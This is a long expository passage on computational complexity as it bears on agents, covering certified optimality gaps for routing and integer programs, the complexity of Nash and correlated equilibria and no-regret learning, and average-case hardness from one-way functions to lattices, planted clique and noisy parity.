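For larger instances, the same method gives a *certified gap*, the difference between the best known tour and the best lower bound. University of Waterloo's *World TSP* reports results for 1,904,711 places. The best known tour is about 7,515,756 km long, and no tour can be more than 3,538 km shorter, so the known tour is within 0.0471 per cent of optimal. A tour from June 2003 was already within 0.083 per cent of the same bound. The October 2025 record was 44 metres shorter than the previous one.

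Size is not a reliable guide to difficulty. The University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances* still lists a gap of about 0.03 per cent for a tour of 33,708 places in Burma, which has fewer than half as many stops as the Korean one.

### Faster solvers for integer programs

*Integer programs* are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to buy. Solving them is NP-hard in general, and they can express most of the problems in this section. Solvers combine a linear program with extra rules and branching, so they can report a certified gap whenever the user stops them. According to *Operational Research* (2023), researchers were routinely solving practical integer programs with thousands of variables to proven optimality by the end of the 1990s.

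Koch, Berthold and colleagues measured later progress by comparing solvers from around 2001 with those from 2020, a study that *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) also discusses. They estimated that better software had made integer programming about 50 times faster and better hardware about 20 times faster, for a combined speed-up of about 1,000 times. The speed-up varies greatly between instances, and the average understates the progress because the old solvers could not finish many instances that modern ones solve in seconds.

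Other measurements also show large gains but come from less neutral sources. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes 21 years of tests of two commercial solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, in which the software alone improved faster than Moore's law. The paper notes that Gurobi's chief executive designed the benchmark and had an incentive to show progress.

### Why guarantees and measurements differ

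An algorithm with ratio 1.5 may return a tour 50 per cent longer than the optimum, and guaranteeing an excess below 0.9 per cent is NP-hard, yet the world tour is within 0.05 per cent of the optimum. The hardness theorem and the measurement are compatible because they concern different instances. Under the theorem, every fast algorithm misses the threshold on some instances, which the proof constructs from 3-SAT formulas. The construction encodes each part of a formula with an error-correcting code, then replaces each check of the code with a gadget. There is no reason to expect the resulting distances to resemble those on a map.

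The instances used to prove the strongest thresholds are also enormous. Håstad's reduction encodes a block of b bits as a table with 2^(2^b) entries, which is about four billion for b = 5. Such instances are unlikely to arise by accident, but the theorem does not rule out hard instances from other sources.

Maps also have structure that the general theorem does not assume. Arora and Mitchell independently showed in the 1990s that polynomial-time algorithms can get within any fixed percentage of the shortest tour when the points lie in a plane and distances are measured in straight lines. The 111/110 threshold therefore does not apply to such instances. This is only part of the explanation, because practical solvers do not use those algorithms.

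A certified gap bounds how far a solution is from optimal on the instance at hand, so the agent needs no theory of where the instance came from. Even the simple camera algorithm provides one. If it picks 400 streets and places 800 cameras, the minimum is at least 400. If the planner then finds that 300 of the cameras are unnecessary, the remaining 500 are at most 25 per cent more than the minimum, whatever the worst case may be. An assignment that satisfies 99.5 per cent of a formula's clauses is likewise within about half a per cent of optimal, because no assignment can satisfy more than 100 per cent.

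The gap also helps an agent decide when to stop searching. A company with a route certified to be within 0.05 per cent of optimal can save at most that much by continuing. The Korean computation shows how much computation the last step can take, and most companies would have used Helsgaun's tour on the first day. But a certificate can be wrong if the software that produces it has errors. *MIP-DD* (Hoen, Kamp and Gleixner, 2024) presents a tool for tracking down such errors in integer-programming solvers.

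### Where the bounds are weak

This approach fails on some small integer programs. In 1999, Cornuéjols and Dawande constructed *market split* problems, in which a company has to divide its retailers between two divisions so that each division gets a fixed share of the sales of every product. If the share is one half, a linear program can meet every target exactly by assigning half of each retailer to each division, even when no assignment of whole retailers can. Branching on one retailer at a time barely helps, because the remaining fractions can usually be adjusted to meet the targets until few retailers are left. The solver therefore tries an exponential number of combinations.

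On random graphs, a solver may find a very good solution but have no efficient way to prove how good it is. Nagda and colleagues studied Max-Cut on random graphs in which every vertex has four neighbours. They gave an efficient method that almost always proves that no cut contains more than 91.6 per cent of the edges. If a conjecture by Kunisky and Yu is correct, no efficient method can reliably prove a bound below 91.1 per cent. There is evidence that the largest cut is almost always smaller than that, so even an agent that had found it would be left with a gap between its cut and the best bound it could reliably and efficiently prove.

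## Equilibria that can be computed

When several agents affect one another's results, each agent's best choice depends on what the others do. Game theorists usually predict that such agents will settle into an *equilibrium*. Finding one can be hard, but some kinds of equilibrium are much easier to compute than others.

The game of Chicken is a small example. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 6. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither does, both get 0. In a *Nash equilibrium*, the players choose independently and none can gain by changing strategy alone. Chicken has three such equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each swerves with probability 2/3. Against such an opponent, swerving earns ⅔ · 6 + ⅓ · 2 ≈ 4.67 on average and going straight earns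 ⅔ · 7 ≈ 4.67, so neither driver can gain by changing strategy.

### The end of a line

Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. NP-hardness is therefore the wrong measure of how hard it is to find one. Suppose a reduction turned every formula into a game whose equilibria showed whether the formula is satisfiable. For an unsatisfiable formula, any equilibrium would then be a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, and most theorists believe that such proofs do not always exist.

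Theorists instead compare the problem with one called *End-of-a-Line*. It involves a very large finite set of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out of it. Two short programs compute which point follows a given one and which precedes it. One known point has an arrow out but none in. A walk along the arrows from there cannot return to an earlier point, because that point would need an extra incoming arrow, so the line must end somewhere. The task is to find that end, or either end of any other line. If each point has a 100-bit label, the line may pass through up to 10³⁰ points, and nobody knows a fast general method.

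*PPAD* is the class of search problems that reduce to End-of-a-Line. The Lemke–Howson algorithm of 1964 finds an equilibrium of any two-player game by following such a line, which places the problem in PPAD (Rubinstein, 2016, *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*). Two teams later proved that every problem in PPAD also reduces to finding a Nash equilibrium, even with two players, so finding one is *PPAD-complete*. PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of hardness than NP-hardness, because PPAD could be easy even if P ≠ NP. But deciding whether a game has an equilibrium with a particular property can be NP-hard. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) gives the example of an equilibrium in which a player sometimes uses a given action.

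Players seem unlikely to find an equilibrium quickly if no computer can, though Roughgarden (2018), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, thinks the relationship between computation and play is more complex. Many games, such as Chicken, have several equilibria, so the concept often gives no definite prediction anyway. A fast algorithm also would not show that players reach equilibrium, because people rarely make decisions by solving linear programs.

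Suppose two players each have N actions and initially know only their own payoffs. To find even an approximate equilibrium with a small enough fixed error, they must exchange a number of bits that grows almost as fast as N², the number of outcomes. This holds however much computing power they have, and the proof needs no unproven assumption. So no learning process in which players respond only to their own payoffs and past play can reach such an equilibrium quickly in every game.

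*Zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, are an exception. A linear program can find the strategy with the highest guaranteed average payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to choose each action a third of the time. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that if each player uses such a strategy, the pair forms a Nash equilibrium.

### Equilibria with a small error

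A pair of strategies is an *ε-Nash equilibrium* if neither player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. Theorists scale payoffs to between 0 and 1, so ε is a fraction of the payoff range.

A simple algorithm achieves ε = 1/2. Alice picks any action, Bob finds his best reply, and Alice finds her best reply to that. Bob keeps his action, and Alice plays each of her two actions half the time. Each player then makes a best reply at least half the time and could gain at most 1 by switching actions in the other half, so the average gain from switching is at most 1/2.

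Better algorithms lowered the error to 0.3393, where it stayed for about 15 years. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis, 2022) then lowered it to 1/3 plus an arbitrarily small amount. In October 2026, *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered it to about 0.3095. OpenAI's Codex proposed the algorithm and developed the proof. Li and Li also mention another preprint that reports improving on 1/3 by 7.5 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

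Jaillet and Farina (2026), in *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games*, reached an approximation error of about 0.293 for games in which both players have the same actions and payoffs. They begin with an auxiliary zero-sum game in which one side picks two actions, i and j, and the other picks k. The first side receives what i earns against k minus what k earns against j. Let v be the average payoff the first side can guarantee.

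- The second side has a mixture x that holds the first side to v. The best reply to x then earns at most v more than x earns against any action, and so at most v more than x earns against itself.
- The first side's best strategy draws i from some mixture a and j from some mixture b. Against any k, a earns at least v more than k earns against b. Taking k from b shows that a earns at least v against b, and taking k from a then shows that a earns at least 2v against itself. No reply earns more than 1, so a player who leaves a gains at most 1 − 2v.

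Either v or 1 − 2v is at most 1/3, so one of the two mixtures gives an error of at most 1/3. Jaillet and Farina then improve a in small steps, solving another zero-sum game at each step. Thirteen steps are enough for an error of 0.3.

Both results are recent preprints. An error of 0.3 is still large, since a player in such an approximate equilibrium may be giving up almost a third of the payoff range.

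The best general method for any smaller fixed ε comes from a sampling argument by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta. Suppose each player has n actions.

1. Take an exact equilibrium, which exists even though nobody has found it. Draw k actions at random from each player's strategy, and let each player choose evenly among their own draws.
2. Against the opponent's draws, an action's average payoff differs from its payoff in the exact equilibrium by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−kε²/2).
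3. The two players have 2n actions in total. If k is greater than 2 ln(4n)/ε², the probability that any of them is off by more than ε/2 is below 1. Some set of draws therefore gets every payoff right to within ε/2.
4. Every drawn action was a best reply in the exact equilibrium. It may now earn ε/2 less, and some other action may earn ε/2 more, so neither player can gain more than ε.

An algorithm can therefore try all strategies of this form in time n^(O(log n / ε²)), which is *quasi-polynomial*, slower than any polynomial but much faster than exponential. This is still too slow to be useful in practice. For 100 actions and ε = 0.1, k is about 1,200, and the algorithm has about 10³⁰⁰ pairs of strategies to try. Even an exact equilibrium takes fewer attempts to find, at most 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, by guessing which actions each player uses and solving for the probabilities.

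Rubinstein gave evidence that no algorithm can do much better for every fixed ε. He proved that for some constant ε, finding an ε-Nash equilibrium takes roughly n^(log n) time, assuming that End-of-a-Line with programs of size n takes time exponential in n, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The refutations of the exponential time hypothesis announced in October 2026 reduce the exponent by less than one logarithmic factor, so they do not contradict this assumption. But his constant is tiny, and nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can reach, say, ε = 0.1.

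### Noise in the payoffs

Like the simplex method, the Lemke–Howson algorithm for finding Nash equilibria in two-player games takes exponential time in the worst case but is usually much faster in practice. Many researchers therefore expected random noise in the payoffs to make equilibria easy to find, just as noise makes linear programs easy for the simplex method. *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria* (Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues, 2020) proved that the problem remains PPAD-hard, under randomised reductions, even when the noise in each payoff is a fixed fraction of the payoff range.

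The proof starts from a hard game and replaces each payoff with a large block of identical copies. If the players spread their choices over many actions, the noise in the payoffs averages out and the original payoffs remain. To force this spread, the proof adds a random zero-sum game. Such a game rarely has an equilibrium with only a few actions, because an outcome that is very good for one player is very bad for the other. Any equilibrium of the noisy game then gives a nearly exact equilibrium of the original.

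Games with entirely random, independent payoffs are much easier to solve. As the number of actions grows, the probability that such a game has an equilibrium in which no player randomises approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) proved hardness for smaller noise, but it also cautions that hardness under noise does not necessarily make games hard in practice.

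### Chicken with a traffic light

The drivers in Chicken could do better with a traffic light. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a device draws a combination of actions from a publicly known distribution and tells each player only their own action. No player can do better by deviating from this recommendation if the others follow theirs.

Let p be the probability that the device tells both drivers to swerve, q that it sends only the first driver straight, r that it sends only the second straight, and s that it sends both straight. When the device tells the first driver to swerve, obeying must pay at least as well as going straight, so

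6p + 2r ≥ 7p + 0r, or 2r ≥ p.

When it tells the first driver to go straight, the condition is 7q + 0s ≥ 6q + 2s, or q ≥ 2s. The second driver's conditions are 2q ≥ p and r ≥ 2s. Together with p + q + r + s = 1 and nonnegative probabilities, these inequalities describe all the correlated equilibria. Because the constraints are linear, a linear program can find a correlated equilibrium, or the one with the highest total payoff, 12p + 9q + 9r.

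With p = q = r = 1/3 and s = 0, each driver gets 5 on average, compared with 4.67 in the mixed Nash equilibrium, where the cars crash one time in nine. The best solution is p = 1/2 and q = r = 1/4, which gives each driver 5.25. This is the maximum because adding the constraints 2q ≥ p and 2r ≥ p gives p ≤ q + r. Since the probabilities sum to 1, p is at most 1/2. The drivers' total payoff is at most 9 + 3p, so it is at most 10.5.

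For two players with 100 actions each, the program has 10,000 variables and 19,800 inequalities about recommendations, which is manageable. For 100 players with two actions each, it has 2¹⁰⁰ variables. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's method can still find an exact correlated equilibrium in polynomial time for many games with short descriptions, such as those in which each player's payoff depends on only a few neighbours.

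### Learning without regret

Players can also reach a weaker kind of equilibrium without a device or a central planner. Suppose a player chooses among n actions in each of T rounds and learns after each round what every action would have earned, on a scale from 0 to 1. The player's *regret* is how much more they would have earned in total by playing the best single action in every round.

The *multiplicative weights* method keeps regret low. It gives every action a weight of 1 and chooses actions with probability proportional to their weights. After each round, it multiplies the weight of an action that would have earned r by e^(ηr), where η is a small positive number. (A close variant multiplies by 1 + ηr.)

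To bound the regret, follow the sum of the weights, which starts at n. If the player expects to earn g in a round, the sum grows in that round by a factor of at most e^(ηg + η²/8), by a standard inequality. The final sum is at least the weight of the best action, which is e^(ηB) if that action would have earned B in total. If the player expects to earn G in total, then ηB ≤ ln n + ηG + η²T/8, so

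average regret = (B − G)/T ≤ ln n / (ηT) + η/8.

With 100 actions and η = 0.4, both terms on the right are 0.05 after about 230 rounds, so the average regret is at most 0.1. Reaching the same bound with a million actions and the same η takes only about 690 rounds. The bound holds however the other players behave.

If all players learn in this way, their average play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. This is a distribution over joint actions from which no player can gain by switching to one fixed action before hearing a recommendation. Suppose a device picks a past round at random and tells each player to repeat their action from that round. A player who switches to a fixed action instead gains exactly their average regret for that action, so if every player's average regret is at most ε, no one can gain more than ε by switching.

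In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies also approach a Nash equilibrium. Because one player's winnings are the other's losses, the payoffs they actually received cancel when their average regrets are added. The sum is therefore the gap between the most Alice could earn against Bob's average strategy and the least Bob could hold her to when she plays her own average strategy. Neither player can gain more than this gap by deviating from the average strategies. With 100 actions each, about 920 rounds guarantee a 0.1-Nash equilibrium.

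### Poker

Two-player poker is zero-sum, but a strategy must specify what to do with every hand after every sequence of bets, so there are too many strategies to list. *Counterfactual regret minimisation*, a method from 2007, runs a separate no-regret learner at each decision point. The regret of the whole strategy is at most the sum of these learners' regrets.

In 2015 Bowling and colleagues used a variant of this method to essentially solve two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and more than 10¹³ decision points. Even an opponent who knew their program's strategy could win, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand. The team could calculate this figure because finding the best reply to a fixed strategy is much easier than finding an equilibrium. The figure is a certified gap, like the one for the world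 tour in the previous section.

The theory offers fewer guarantees in games with more than two players. The program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit poker in 2019, although no theorem shows that its training approaches a Nash equilibrium. Even a Nash strategy would not protect a player from losing, because the others might play different equilibria or none at all.

### What coarse equilibria allow

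A coarse correlated equilibrium can include actions that no sensible player would choose. Suppose two friends each go to café A or café B, and each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet and 0.1 if they don't. The first friend can also take a slow road to café A, which lowers their payoff by 0.1. This action is *dominated*, because the direct road is better whatever the other friend does.

Suppose a device sends both friends to café B half the time and to café A the other half, with the first friend taking the slow road to A. The first friend gets 0.95 on average. Always taking the direct road to the same café would give only 0.55, because the friends would miss each other half the time. The second friend has no reason to switch either, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because the first friend, when told to take the slow road to A, would take the direct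 road instead.

Multiplicative weights would not produce this behaviour, because the slow road loses weight relative to the direct one in every round. With η = 0.4, the slow road has about a ten-thousandth of the direct road's weight after 230 rounds. But low regret alone does not rule out this behaviour.

### Swap regret

*Swap regret* is how much more a player could have earned by consistently replacing some actions with others, for example by taking the direct road whenever they took the slow one. Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, compare it to the regret of a forecaster who wishes she had said 40 per cent on the days she gave a 70 per cent chance of rain, because it rained on 40 per cent of them. If every player's average swap regret tends to zero, their average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.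 Low swap regret also protects a learner from manipulation by opponents, whereas some methods with low ordinary regret can be manipulated.

Until 2023, the best algorithms for bringing a player's average swap regret below ε needed a number of rounds that grew slightly faster than n, the number of actions. That year, Peng and Rubinstein and, independently, *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* presented nearly the same new method. It runs several ordinary no-regret learners that update at different speeds and plays the average of their strategies. It needs (log n / ε)^(O(1/ε)) rounds, which grows far more slowly with n but is exponential in 1/ε. For 100 actions and ε = 0.1, ignoring hidden constants, the older bound is about 46,000 rounds and the new one about 4 × 10¹⁶. At the same ε, the new bound is smaller only above about 10²⁴ actions.

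That many actions is not unusual in *extensive-form* games, which, like poker, have several moves. A player with 80 yes-or-no decisions has about 10²⁴ complete plans. For any fixed ε, the new method finds an ε-correlated equilibrium of such a game in polynomial time, which many researchers had thought impossible.

*The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves that learning of this kind cannot always reach a much smaller error efficiently. In some extensive-form games, any learner, even one with unlimited computing power, needs exponentially many rounds to bring its swap regret below a certain inverse polynomial in the size of the game. It is still an open question whether other methods can efficiently find accurate correlated equilibria of these games.

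Anagnostides and colleagues also showed that correlated equilibria can be as hard to compute as Nash equilibria when each player chooses a point in a high-dimensional cube. In their game, the first player chooses x and tries to match the second player's point y, while the second player tries to match f(x) for a given function f. In a Nash equilibrium, x = y = f(x), so x is a fixed point of f, and finding such a point is PPAD-hard.

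A correlated equilibrium need not give such a point directly, because the players might cycle through several points. The proof therefore uses functions that move each point x only a small part of the way towards f(x). A short cycle then stays in a small region, and its points must be nearly fixed. The full proof combines several step sizes to handle patterns more complicated than cycles. It covers approximate equilibria that mix a polynomial number of outcomes.

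For games with linear constraints and payoffs linear in each player's strategy, PPAD-hardness was proved only for exponentially small errors. For larger errors, the hardness result relies on a conjecture that OpenAI claims to have proved, but the researchers won't treat it as established until human experts have checked the proof. The problem becomes easier again when players have fewer ways to deviate. *Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games* (2024) gives efficient algorithms for players who may replace recommendations only according to a linear rule.

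### Good equilibria and bad ones

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The concepts that are easier to compute therefore allow more outcomes, so their predictions are less specific. An agent may also care which equilibrium it reaches. In Chicken, a linear program finds the best correlated equilibrium, but in games with many players, finding the best one can be much harder than finding an arbitrary one. Barman and Ligett proved in 2015 that for games with many players and short descriptions, it is NP-hard to find any coarse correlated equilibrium with a higher total payoff than the worst one.

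In some games, even the worst equilibrium is fairly good. The *price of anarchy* compares the best possible outcome with the worst equilibrium. Roughgarden showed that any bound on it proved by a certain standard argument also holds for every coarse correlated equilibrium. In one common traffic model, each driver chooses a route and the delay on each road grows linearly with the number of cars. Total delay in any coarse correlated equilibrium is then at most 2.5 times the minimum, so drivers who learn by multiplicative weights will end up near or below that bound, whichever equilibrium they approach.

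## Problems that stay hard on average

Worst-case hardness would matter little to most agents if hard instances were rare, but cryptographers rely on problems that are hard on almost every instance that some simple random procedure produces. Nobody has proved that any problem in NP has this property, because a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. The evidence that such problems exist consists of reductions from other problems that seem hard, proofs that particular kinds of algorithm fail, and decades of unsuccessful attempts to find better algorithms.

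### How rare the slow instances must be

Average-case complexity studies a problem together with a distribution over its instances. The obvious definition of "fast on average", polynomial expected running time, is fragile, as Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) show in *Average-Case Complexity*. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on every n-bit input except one, on which it takes 2ⁿ. If all 2ⁿ inputs are equally likely, the slow one adds only one step to the average, which stays polynomial. Squaring the running time on each input makes the average exponential, although squaring should not turn a fast algorithm into a slow one. Using the median is no better, because an algorithm that takes exponential time on 30 per cent of inputs could count as fast.

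Levin's definition, from 1986, instead limits how common slow inputs may be. In an equivalent form, an algorithm is polynomial on average if there are a constant c > 0 and a polynomial p such that, for inputs of size n and every T,

Pr[ running time > T ] ≤ p(n) / T^c.

With c = 1/2, for example, inputs that take more than a trillion steps may have probability at most p(n) divided by a million. Impagliazzo, in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, interprets this condition as a limit on anyone who poses problems, because finding a slow instance by random sampling takes so long that the poser has at most a polynomial advantage over the solver. A problem is *hard on average* for a distribution if no algorithm meets the condition.

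An NP-hardness proof does not show that a problem is hard on average. The reduction in the first section turns 3-SAT formulas into graphs made of triangles, with extra lines between contradictory literals. Random graphs almost never look like that, so an algorithm could fail on all of these graphs and still succeed on almost every random one. Levin therefore required that his reductions not produce any instance of the target problem much more often than that problem's own distribution does.

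Some problems are complete in this stricter sense. In one, an instance is a random program with an input and a time limit, and the question is whether some sequence of guesses makes the program accept within that limit. If this problem is easy on average, so is every NP problem under any distribution that a polynomial-time program can sample from. The theory can't cover all distributions, because average-case and worst-case difficulty coincide under the universal distribution. It also reveals little about natural cases such as random 3-SAT, as Bogdanov and Trevisan acknowledge.

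### Five possible worlds

In 1995 Impagliazzo described five worlds, one for each way in which the main questions about average-case hardness might turn out.

| World | What is true there | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Solve any problem whose solutions it can check |
| Heuristica | NP is hard in the worst case but easy on average | Solve almost every problem it meets |
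| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Set hard problems, but not ones to which it knows the answer |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography is impossible | Set hard problems to which it knows the answer |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible | Agree on a secret with a stranger while others listen |

Heuristica looks almost as good as Algorithmica, but the time needed to solve a problem there may depend on how long someone took to think it up. Impagliazzo imagines that solving a problem always takes twice as long as thinking it up, and that each solution leads to the next problem. If the first problem takes one hour to think up and two to solve, the second takes three hours to reach and another six to solve. The time to reach each problem triples, so the eleventh would take 59,049 hours, or nearly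 seven years, to reach. A researcher might notice this slowdown, but an agent that met only ready-made problems would not.

Impagliazzo considers Pessiland the worst of the five, because problems are hard and nobody can use their hardness for cryptography. But because Pessiland has no one-way functions, an agent there could learn to predict an unknown program by watching its inputs and outputs, in polynomial time on average, if the inputs come from a distribution it can sample.

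Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was closest to the real world, but warned that all public-key systems then considered secure depended on a few problems in number theory.

### Problems that only the poser can solve

A function f is *one-way* if a computer can calculate f(x) quickly but, given f(x) for a random x, any polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input with the same output. A negligible chance is one that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial as x gets longer. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate. Anyone can multiply 53 by 71 to get 3,763, but recovering the factors takes some searching. For primes with hundreds of digits, no known method can recover them in a practical amount of time on an ordinary computer, although a large quantum computer could.

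With a one-way function f, an agent can set problems that it can solve and others can't. It picks x at random, computes y = f(x), and asks for any input that f maps to y. Since a few clauses can describe each logical step in computing f, the agent can also write the question as a 3-SAT formula. The formula is always satisfiable, but every polynomial-time SAT solver would fail on almost all formulas made this way.

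Conversely, if a program turns random bits into hard problems together with their solutions, the function from the bits to the problem must be one-way. Anyone who could invert that function could find bits that produce the same problem, run the program on them, and read off the solution.

One-way functions are also enough to build *pseudorandom generators*, which stretch a short random string into a long one that no efficient observer can tell from coin tosses. So if one-way functions exist, some simple processes have patterns that no efficient learner can find. The refutations of the exponential time hypothesis announced in October 2026 do not undermine one-way functions, because the new algorithms still take far more than polynomial time.

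### From the worst lattice to a random one

Confidence in a one-way function usually comes from failed attempts to break it, but for some lattice problems there is also a proof that random instances are hard if a related problem is hard in the worst case. A *lattice* is a regular grid of points formed by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of some basic vectors. Finding its shortest non-zero vector is easy in two dimensions but seems very hard in hundreds, even approximately. Ajtai proved in 1996 that a fast algorithm for random instances of a certain lattice problem could be used to solve a related problem quickly on every lattice. So if no fast algorithm solves the related problem on every lattice, random instances of the first problem are hard too.

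*On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (Regev 2024, first published in 2005) gives such a reduction for *learning with errors* (LWE). The task is to find n secret numbers from random linear equations modulo p whose right-hand sides are slightly wrong. If p is 13 and the secret numbers are 3 and 5, the equation with coefficients 4 and 7 should have 8 on the right-hand side, because 4 · 3 + 7 · 5 = 47 leaves remainder 8 when divided by 13, but the solver might see 9.

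An easy first step shows how such reductions work. Suppose a solver succeeds for only one secret in a thousand, and let s be a secret on which it fails.

1. Pick a random list of numbers t, and add to each right-hand side what t would contribute to that equation.
2. The new equations have the same coefficients and the same errors, but their secret is s + t, which is completely random.
3. Run the solver, subtract t from its answer, and check the result against the original equations. Repeat with a new t until it fits.

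About a thousand attempts should be enough, so no secret is much harder than a typical one. Regev's main theorem extends this to the lattices themselves, using an LWE solver to find shorter and shorter lattice vectors. If the typical error αp exceeds 2√n, an efficient solver for random LWE gives an efficient quantum algorithm that approximates two standard problems on every lattice to within a factor of about n/α. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this is about n^1.5 with the settings in his cryptosystem, or 11,000 for n = 500. Peikert later removed the quantum step, but his version covers only one of the two lattice problems and needs either an exponentially large p or a less standard assumption.

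The reduction is proved, but it shows that LWE is hard only if approximating these lattice problems is hard in the worst case. These approximation problems are probably not NP-hard, because both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs when the approximation is this rough. LWE could therefore be easy even if P ≠ NP.

### Why P ≠ NP may not be enough

Theorists would like to prove that if P ≠ NP, some problem in NP is hard on average. For larger classes such as PSPACE, they have proved that worst-case and average-case hardness are equivalent. But for NP, Bogdanov and Trevisan showed that the usual kind of reduction, called *non-adaptive*, almost certainly can't exist. Such a reduction decides whether any formula is satisfiable by sending queries to an average-case solver, all chosen before the first answer arrives. Its existence would imply that NP/poly = coNP/poly, which most theorists doubt.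 Roughly, this equality means that every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof that a computer can check with the help of a fixed hint for each input length.

Feigenbaum and Fortnow had already proved a special case, in which each question on its own looks like a random instance. They let a prover answer the questions. The prover must back every "yes" with a short proof, so it can lie only by saying "no" too often. If the hint gives the share of random instances whose answer is "yes", a checker can run the reduction many times, count the "yes" answers, and notice if many are missing. An honest prover could then convince the checker that a formula is unsatisfiable.

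The barrier does not cover reductions that choose each question after seeing earlier answers, or that inspect the solver's code. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) takes another route. It proves that one-way functions exist if and only if it is *mildly* hard on average to find the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a given time. Mildly hard means that, for some polynomial q, every efficient algorithm errs on at least a fraction 1/q(n) of n-bit strings. Fewer than one string in a million can be compressed by more than 20 bits, so an algorithm that always answers "about n" is rarely far off. The difficulty is in recognising the few strings whose hidden patterns allow a shorter program.

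According to *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024), Liu and Pass followed this in 2021 with a similar equivalence for a problem that is NP-complete under randomised reductions. The equivalence still concerns the problem's average-case hardness, which NP-completeness does not guarantee. Hirahara (2023) came closer to a purely worst-case criterion by showing that, if NP is hard in the worst case, one-way functions exist exactly when approximating a related measure, distributional Kolmogorov complexity, is NP-hard under randomised reductions. A proof of that NP-hardness would rule out both Heuristica and Pessiland.

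### A clique hidden in a random graph

Other problems seem hard on average, although no one has linked them to a worst-case assumption. The best known is *planted clique*. In a graph of 10,000 points, each pair is joined with probability 1/2. Someone then secretly picks 40 points and joins them all to each other. The task is to find those 40.

A random graph with n points has on average C(n, k) · 2^(−k(k−1)/2) cliques of size k, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points. For n = 10,000, this is about 26,000 cliques of 20 points, 12 of 21, and 0.0025 of 22. The largest chance clique therefore usually has 21 points, below the textbook estimate of 2 log₂ n ≈ 26.6, which is accurate only for much larger graphs. The expected number of chance cliques with 40 points is about 10⁻¹²³, so a solver with unlimited time could find the answer with almost no chance of error.

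Finding the hidden clique quickly is harder. Each member has about 20 extra neighbours, too few to stand out when the number of neighbours of an ordinary point varies around 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50. *Spectral methods*, which combine the evidence from all pairs of points at once, need a clique of roughly √n = 100 points. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, reports that polynomial-time algorithms can find cliques as small as any fixed fraction of √n, but that nobody has done better despite decades of effort.

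Solvers can find cliques smaller than √n by guessing some of the members. If a solver guesses four members correctly and keeps only the points joined to all four, about 625 outsiders remain with the other 36 members, or 661 points in total. Since 36 is well above √661 ≈ 26, a spectral method should work. There are about 6.5 × 10¹² groups of four mutually joined points, and 91,390 of them lie inside the hidden clique, so the solver needs roughly 70 million attempts, which is feasible. But with a million points and a hidden clique of 50, it would have to guess about ten members, which takes some 10³⁰ attempts. The clique of 40 is in the "hard" range only in the sense that this method's running time grows faster than any polynomial as the graph grows.

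Researchers have proved that several families of algorithms fail when the clique is much smaller than √n. One is the *sum-of-squares hierarchy*, a series of increasingly large semidefinite programs that is among the most powerful general tools for such problems. Researchers conjecture that every polynomial-time algorithm fails, but no one has proved it. Many results about other statistical problems assume this conjecture, including results on finding a few important variables in noisy data.

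### Learning a parity from noisy examples

Learning can be hard on average too. In *parity with noise*, the learner has to find a secret set of positions in n-bit strings. Each example is a random string labeled by whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even, but a fraction ε of the labels, chosen at random, are wrong. Without noise, each example is a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination solves the system from little more than n examples.

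Noise ruins this method because elimination adds equations together. If 10 per cent of labels are wrong, the sum of m equations is correct with probability ½ + ½ · 0.8^m. With n = 1,000, elimination typically adds about 500 equations, so the advantage over guessing is about 10⁻⁴⁹. Picking 1,000 equations at a time until all are correct would take about 6 × 10⁴⁵ attempts. According to Regev, the best known algorithm is by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman. It combines far fewer equations at a time but needs 2^(O(n/log n)) of them to choose from. A learner with unlimited time would still need only a number of examples proportional to n.

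Parity with noise is LWE with p = 2, but Regev's theorem requires p > 2√n, so it does not cover this case. Regev notes that the failure to prove hardness for small p may indicate that the problem is easier than people believe.

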